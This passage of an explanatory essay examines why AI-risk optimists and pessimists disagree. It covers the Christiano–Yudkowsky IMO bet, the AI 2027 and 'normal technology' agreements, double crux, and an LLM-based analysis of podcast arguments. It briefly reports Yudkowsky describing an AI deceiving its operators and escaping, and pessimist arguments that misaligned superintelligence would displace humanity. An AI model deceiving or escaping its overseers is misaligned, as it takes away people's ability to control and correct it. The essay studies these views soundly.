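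Ngo and Yudkowsky's debate led to a different kind of disagreement, about how to judge an abstract idea. Yudkowsky argued that any plan powerful enough to change the world must come from a process that searches for ways to reach a goal and get around obstacles. He called this "consequentialism" and thought it made such AI dangerous by default. Ngo doubted that the concept was precise enough to support predictions, and wanted to see impressive predictions made in advance. Yudkowsky thought this was the wrong standard. He compared it to asking Newton to prove the worth of calculus by producing something valuable with it, instead of asking whether the planets move as the mathematics implies.

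They were arguing about epistemic standards, and a new fact about AI might not have helped. Shah had already described a similar difference between MIRI, which considered its arguments very strong, and Paul Christiano, who found them plausible but not extremely strong evidence. Christiano's greater uncertainty made him much more optimistic.

### One bet, and why there weren't more

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether powerful AI would arrive gradually or suddenly. Christiano expected companies to scale up existing technology, with steadily growing effects. Yudkowsky expected a breakthrough that would surprise people and soon produce systems able to save or destroy the world.

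After a long search, Christiano and Yudkowsky found one prediction on which they differed: whether AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, gave this 8% and recorded Yudkowsky's forecast as 16%. Yudkowsky therefore thought a gold medal twice as likely as Christiano did, while Christiano thought failure only 1.1 times as likely as Yudkowsky did (92% ÷ 84%). Christiano also said in advance how he would update some of his views. For example, a gold medal might raise his probability of a very fast takeoff from 30% to 50%.

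OpenAI's system reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, according to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*, and Christiano confirmed that the prediction had come true. But the result was weak evidence about the larger dispute. Epoch AI's *We Didn't Learn Much from the IMO* (2025) argues that AI systems were already performing at about that level. Christiano had warned in 2022 that the bet had little bearing on whether AI progress is continuous.

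Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find a fair bet on the deeper question. Christiano gave higher odds than Yudkowsky did that the world economy would double within a four-year period before AI could end the world. But Yudkowsky could hardly win such a bet before 2045 unless the world was about to end. Some factual disagreements are therefore very hard to settle in time for the answer to be useful.

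### Eleven agreements in 2025

The two teams behind a 2025 joint statement were much further apart in outlook. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and quickly transforms the world. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied to this kind of forecast in *AI as Normal Technology*, arguing that AI will spread gradually, like electricity or the internet. In July 2025, members of both teams spent two days at a workshop looking for strongly held disagreements about the next few years, and were surprised to find none. That November they listed 11 points of agreement in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

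Two of these points together resemble what Sabien counts as success in double crux, where the two sides agree on the same if-then statements rather than on the original question. Both teams accept that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, and that it won't be one if companies build and deploy strong AGI within a decade. Strong AGI here means AI that matches the best humans at virtually everything people can do, but works faster and more cheaply.

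They disagree about whether that will happen. Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a company can develop strong AGI in a laboratory, because development would need feedback from real-world use, which takes time. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the *AI 2027* team says its biggest disagreement with them is whether AI will start improving itself in an accelerating loop within two to ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that if this happens, they are more likely to be wrong about AI in general.

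This is good evidence that the two teams disagree largely about facts that people may be able to check within a decade. But a technology can stop being normal without causing a catastrophe, so the teams could still disagree about the danger even if strong AGI arrived tomorrow. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland think that methods of controlling AI will fail as systems become increasingly superhuman, unless researchers have solved alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor have more confidence in those methods. The groups in the 2023 collaboration also disagreed about the danger when they assumed the same events.

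The teams also agreed on several policies, such as independent audits, whistleblower protections and not letting today's AI control critical systems. The burden of these policies is small compared with a catastrophe, so people with very different forecasts can support them. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project has since proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, which is far more demanding.

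Narayanan and Kapoor could object to such a delay without mentioning dates, since they believe governments shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that others can reasonably reject. The workshop focused on predictions, so it was unlikely to reveal a disagreement about when governments may use force.

Opponents can also agree on a forecast and both be wrong. Both teams thought AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but by October 2026 it had solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics.

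### Are the cruxes real?

People don't always know why they believe something. Sabien describes someone who supports school dress codes because they think dress codes reduce distraction and make class differences less visible. If this person learned that dress codes do neither, they might drop the idea or discover other reasons for liking it. People who want to win an argument may also hide their real crux among a dozen weaker points.

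CFAR's fourth step, imagining each answer, is supposed to catch these mistakes, but it relies on the same introspection that may have caused them. It is more reliable to record how much each answer would change a forecast, as Christiano did, and check the forecast once the answer is known. If someone settles B and neither person changes their view of A, B wasn't their crux.

Another problem is that a belief may rest on many considerations, none of them decisive. Shapira found Hanson's position hard to attack because so many studies and claims supported one another. CFAR recognises such cases and imagines someone with eight reasons for a belief, any five of which would be enough. That person would have no reason to change their mind until they had lost four of the arguments, though an opponent who had won three in a row would probably think them stubborn.

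CFAR advises people to admit this and carry on in whatever way seems best. That is sensible for a conversation, but it makes the result harder to interpret. If two people search for an hour and find no crux, their values may differ, or they may have needed to discuss four questions instead of one. We would expect the best shared crux to have a small effect, as it did in the 2023 collaboration, if many participants' beliefs depended on several questions.

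People can also choose a crux that neither of them knows enough to judge. A reader of Sabien's chapter saw this happen in a discussion with several people who practise double crux, and likened it to judging whether a surgeon is cutting correctly when nobody present knows any medicine. The group searched their own beliefs for a testable question, when the reader thinks they should have consulted books and specialists. Ben and Nora could make the same mistake about treaty inspections, and would learn more from an expert on data centres than from each other.

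Double crux may help for reasons other than the search for a crux. A commenter on the forum version of *Double Crux* suspected that the method helps mainly by giving people something to do other than try to win. Sabien acknowledged that the method had "yet to receive formal study". Researchers could test it by randomly assigning pairs of optimists and pessimists to double crux or to an ordinary discussion of the same length, then comparing how well each person does on a blind ideological Turing test.

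The people in these exchanges are also unusual. Rosenberg and colleagues chose participants partly for being collaborative, and few people would spend 80 hours on a disagreement or let MIRI publish their chat logs. One reply is that if even these volunteers can understand each other and still disagree, better explanations alone probably won't get less patient people to agree.

That reply works for misunderstanding but not for values. Yudkowsky, Ngo, Shah and Christiano all chose to work on preventing an AI catastrophe, so they probably agree that preventing one matters a great deal. They would likely find factual cruxes with one another even if values explained much of the disagreement between people who worry about AI and people who don't.

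## Expert interviews: which premises do optimists and pessimists dispute?

Few people would spend weeks arguing about AI risk for a study, but many have explained their views in long interviews. Guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast include AI researchers, company leaders and economists, who usually talk for two to three hours. Koçak and colleagues used language models to extract the arguments about AI from 491 of its first 493 episodes, released between April 2018 and March 2026; they couldn't get the other two. They posted their results in December 2025 and revised them in September 2026. They conclude that optimists and pessimists about existential risk disagree mainly about causes and forecasts, and much less about values.

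### From an interview to a list of premises

The models first summarised what each guest said about AI's risks and effects, leaving out Fridman's side of the conversation. From these summaries they extracted 1,943 conclusions, along with the premises behind each one, meaning the statements that a speaker relies on to support it. Koçak and colleagues sort premises into five types:

| Type | What it states | Example |
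|---|---|---|
| Definition | What a term means or covers | True connection means being deeply seen and understood (Eugenia Kuyda, founder of the AI companion app Replika) |
| Current fact | What is or has been the case | No complex software has ever stayed free of bugs indefinitely (Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher) |
| Forecast | What will be the case | Superintelligence will emerge gradually (Yann LeCun) |
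| Cause | How one thing affects another | A personal AI assistant will block other AIs' attempts to manipulate its owner (LeCun) |
| Evaluation | What is good or bad | Moving people from worse jobs to better ones is desirable (Sam Altman, head of OpenAI) |

People rarely state every premise. The investor Ray Dalio told Fridman that automation takes people's jobs and widens the gap between rich and poor, and concluded that society should treat this as an emergency. That conclusion follows only if harm to many people calls for emergency action even when the average person gains. The models treated his argument as intended to be coherent, so they added this premise and marked it as unstated.

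About three-quarters of the conclusions needed at least one such addition. Speakers left 42.5% of their evaluations unstated, compared with about 9% of current facts and 5% of forecasts. Koçak and colleagues suggest that people consider their values and definitions too obvious to mention.

Two models, DeepSeek and Claude, did each task separately. A third, GPT-4.1, compared their answers with the source and made the final decision.

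### Finding the root of a disagreement

On existential risk, the models found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. Pairing every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker gave 9,182 pairs. The models classified 7,526 of these pairs (82%) as conclusions that no one person could hold together.

The models then looked for premises on which the two speakers contradicted each other, and sorted these disagreements into roots and dependents. Suppose Nora thinks safety testing will keep up with AI because she expects slow progress, while Ben thinks it won't because he expects a sudden leap. If they agreed about the speed of progress, they would also agree about testing, so the disagreement about speed is the root and the one about testing is its dependent.

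One of the pairs was LeCun and Yampolskiy. LeCun concluded that people overstate the risk of an AI catastrophe and can manage it by developing AI gradually. Yampolskiy concluded that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence, any more than they can build a perpetual motion machine. The models found seven disagreements between them, including three roots:

1. **A forecast.** LeCun expects AI to become smarter gradually, which leaves time to add safeguards. Yampolskiy expects systems that keep improving, start to modify themselves and come into contact with malicious people.
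2. **A cause.** LeCun thinks good AI systems could stop rogue ones. Yampolskiy thinks an existential catastrophe would leave no second chance.
3. **A current fact.** LeCun argues that people have always found countermeasures to new technology. For Yampolskiy, that record says nothing about disasters from which nobody recovers.

According to the models, the other four disagreements depend on the first. They include whether engineers can build obedience into an AI system and whether making AI better also makes it safer, as happened with jet engines.

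Some of this sorting is doubtful. The two forecasts are compatible, because AI could improve gradually and also begin to modify itself. And if Yampolskiy came to expect gradual progress, he would presumably still think that nobody can verify a self-modifying system with complete certainty. The disagreement about obedience would then remain, which would make it a root disagreement too.

The two may also disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Engineers made jet engines safe over decades without proving that none would fail, and LeCun is content with that kind of safety, while Yampolskiy wants a guarantee. A third person could agree with LeCun that good engineering will keep the risk low and with Yampolskiy that it can't remove the risk, and still have to decide whether a low risk is acceptable. That decision depends partly on values, but the models recorded no evaluations among LeCun's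 15 premises or Yampolskiy's eight. Koçak and colleagues are surely right that both men treat human extinction as unacceptable, but two people can agree on that and accept very different chances of it.

### What the two sides disagreed about

In 49 of the 7,526 contradictory pairs, the models couldn't find a specific disagreement between premises. The table gives average percentages for the other 7,477.

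| Type | Share of premises | Share of all disagreements | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | 28.6 | 36.9 | 40.1 |
| Forecast | 10.7 | 25.3 | 25.7 |
| Current fact | 38.6 | 18.7 | 19.0 |
| Evaluation | 16.6 | 16.1 | 11.1 |
| Definition | 5.5 | 3.1 | 4.0 |

The baseline in the first column is the share of root disagreements we would expect to be about each type of premise if every premise were equally likely to cause one. LeCun and Yampolskiy gave 23 premises between them: 12 current facts, seven causes, three forecasts and one definition. The baseline for forecasts is therefore about 13%, but one of their three root disagreements (33%) was about a forecast.

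Evaluations made up 16.6% of premises but only 11.1% of root disagreements. If speakers had been equally likely to dispute every type of premise, the two shares would have matched, so root disagreements about values were only two-thirds as common as expected. Root disagreements about forecasts were more than twice as common as expected.

However, the baseline assumes that every premise is equally likely to meet an opposing one. LeCun mentioned three facts about biological and chemical weapons, but Yampolskiy didn't discuss these weapons, so those facts couldn't cause a disagreement. The low figure for current facts may therefore mean that optimists and pessimists cite different facts, rather than that they agree on the facts.

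The large number of pairs also makes the results look more certain than they are, because each conclusion appears in dozens of pairs. Koçak and colleagues allowed for this by repeatedly drawing random samples of the conclusions and recalculating the results. This put the shortfall in root disagreements about values between 2.7 and 7.9 percentage points. The real uncertainty is larger, because the method treats the conclusions as independent even though one guest could supply several.

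The shortfall also disappears when dependent disagreements are included. Evaluations made up 16.1% of all disagreements, almost exactly their share of premises. Koçak and colleagues write that their conclusions hold for all disagreements as well as for roots, but their conclusion about evaluations doesn't. The models classified many of the disagreements over values as dependent on something else.

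That judgment is often reasonable, because someone who expects a catastrophe will want more money for AI safety and may stop wanting it if their forecast changes. But the claim that values matter less than expected depends on how well the models recognise roots, and DeepSeek and Claude both matched the final answer in only 72.5% of cases.

The finding that most root disagreements were about causes or forecasts is much more secure. Together, these two types made up about 66% of root disagreements. They would still make up more than half if the true share of evaluations were twice the measured share and every mislabelled case had been counted as a cause or a forecast.

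Optimists and pessimists relied on values to a similar extent. Within a given topic, they also used a similar mix of premise types, though pessimists gave slightly more premises for each conclusion.

### Jobs and AI companions

Koçak and colleagues ran the same analysis on two other debates, about AI's effects on jobs and on human relationships. The figures in the table are percentages.

| Type | Jobs: premises | Jobs: root disagreements | Relationships: premises | Relationships: root disagreements |
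|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | 29.0 | 37.8 | 24.0 | 42.3 |
| Forecast | 18.9 | 47.8 | 12.1 | 10.7 |
| Current fact | 33.8 | 7.5 | 34.2 | 6.9 |
| Evaluation | 15.8 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 29.6 |
| Definition | 2.5 | 0.2 | 4.1 | 10.4 |

Values mattered even less in the debate about jobs than in the one about existential risk. Optimists expected new jobs to replace old ones, as they have after earlier inventions, and pessimists thought AI would break this pattern. The exception was Altman and Dalio, who both expected AI or automation to eliminate jobs. Two of their four root disagreements were about values, including whether a change that helps the average person but harms many others calls for urgent action.

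Values and definitions seem to matter more in the debate about relationships. Kuyda told Fridman that 80% of conversations with Replika make people feel better straight away. In a separate interview, the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman didn't question results like these, but he preferred real human contact and was concerned about AI personas on dating apps. More data on users' moods wouldn't settle whether comfort from a machine is worth as much as comfort from a friend.

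The sample of 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions is too small to be sure of this difference. The share of evaluations among root disagreements could plausibly be from 9 percentage points below the baseline to 17 above it. Even in this debate, causes were the largest category. Only 26% of the pairs contradicted each other, because many optimists and pessimists were talking about different things. For example, AI companions could both comfort lonely people and manipulate children.

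The debate about relationships shows that the models can find disagreements about values when speakers express them. So the low figure for existential risk can't be entirely due to the method overlooking values. But a quarter of the premises about relationships were evaluations, so the models had more to find in that debate.

### Is the dispute really not about values?

Koçak and colleagues wrote in the abstract of an earlier version of their paper that neither existential risk nor jobs involves "significant disagreements on moral values". In the revised paper, they claim only that disagreements on these topics are not *primarily* moral. This weaker claim fits the data better, since about one in nine root disagreements over existential risk was about an evaluation.

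Speakers may never state the values that motivate them. Koçak and colleagues give two replies to this objection. First, the models recover unstated premises, so the analysis still includes values that speakers take for granted. Second, the 2023 adversarial collaboration reached the same conclusion after two months of debate, which gave participants ample opportunity to reveal unstated values.

The first reply deals with only part of the objection. The models add a value when an argument doesn't make sense without it. If someone doubts that AI is dangerous because they dislike regulation, their argument may make sense without mentioning regulation, so the models would not add that dislike. The test for roots can't detect it either, because the test identifies which disagreement logically depends on which, while motivated reasoning is about what caused a belief. Koçak and colleagues accept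 this limit. They analyse the reasons people give in public and make no claim about why people give them.

The method also can't measure how much people value things, because an evaluation in its scheme states only that something is good or bad. Two guests could both say that extinction is bad and medical progress is good, and the models would find no conflict, even if one guest would accept a 5% risk of extinction for faster cures and the other would refuse 0.1%. The threshold form of the values explanation is about this kind of difference. Two people who agree on the risk but disagree about a pause might also both count as pessimists, in which case the models would never compare them.

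LeCun's interview shows that comparing single conclusions can leave out a lot. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he says that many doomers "don't think that people are fundamentally good". He also warns that locking AI away for safety would lead to a very bad future, in which a few companies control what everyone reads and hears. Neither remark is among the 15 premises that the models compared with Yampolskiy's. The first concerns a belief about human nature. The second is a value judgment that could make LeCun less willing than Yampolskiy to accept strict controls at any given level of risk.

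The second reply is weaker still, because the 2023 collaboration didn't measure values, and none of the four explanations that Rosenberg and colleagues examined was about values. The researchers did suggest that personality and social incentives might partly explain the groups' different worldviews. They also asked how far beliefs about AI come from something other than rational argument, and cited research on motivated reasoning. But the search for cruxes directed participants towards facts. The collaboration therefore supports the finding that the two sides disagree about causes and forecasts, but it isn't evidence that they share the same values.

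Koçak and colleagues also catalogued the causal arguments on each side. The most common pessimistic argument, from 12 speakers, was that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would displace humanity. The most common optimistic one, from 10 speakers, was that current research offers no credible route to superintelligence in the near future. But some of the podcast's guests clearly had different values too. One thought that extinction caused by AI would be less bad than extinction caused by a disease, because AI might go on to do something interesting in the universe. Two others argued that a world without conscious minds would have no value. People with such different values could agree on the probability of human extinction and still disagree about how much it matters.

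### Standards of evidence, and who checked the models

None of the five types is specific to disagreements about standards of evidence. The investor Marc Andreessen told Fridman that nobody can test the arguments for existential risk, while Eliezer Yudkowsky described a specific way in which an AI system could deceive its operators and escape. The models classified their dispute over testability as a disagreement about current facts, and a related dispute over what counts as science as a disagreement about definitions. In a few other pairs, Koçak and colleagues themselves classified disputes over the validity of a probability estimate as evaluations. They acknowledge this gap. Because of it, some of the 11.1% has nothing to do with morality, and some of the disagreements about "facts" are about standards of evidence.

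Two doctoral students checked the models' first stage by extracting the arguments from 30 summaries themselves and then reviewing the models' extractions from the same summaries. Both accepted 196 of the 200 arguments without reservation, and neither found anything invented. In an earlier round, at least one of them had been only partly satisfied with 11 of 109 arguments.

This is good evidence that the models can list the premises in a summary. It doesn't show that the summaries were faithful to the interviews, and the students didn't check the later stages, in which the models classified each disagreement by type and decided which were roots. When DeepSeek and Claude found the same disagreement about existential risk, they agreed on its type about 85% of the time, but two models can make the same mistake. Having people classify a few hundred of the disagreements without seeing the models'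 answers would show how far to trust the percentages.

Another limitation is that Fridman chooses the guests. Koçak and colleagues attribute the large number of facts and causes to the podcast's focus on science and technology. Interviews with religious leaders or politicians might include many more disputes about values.

The interviews also took place up to eight years apart. A guest in 2018 and another in 2026 could make different forecasts just because the second had seen far better AI systems, and the models would count this as a disagreement. Comparing only interviews from the same year would show how many of the disagreements about forecasts arose this way.
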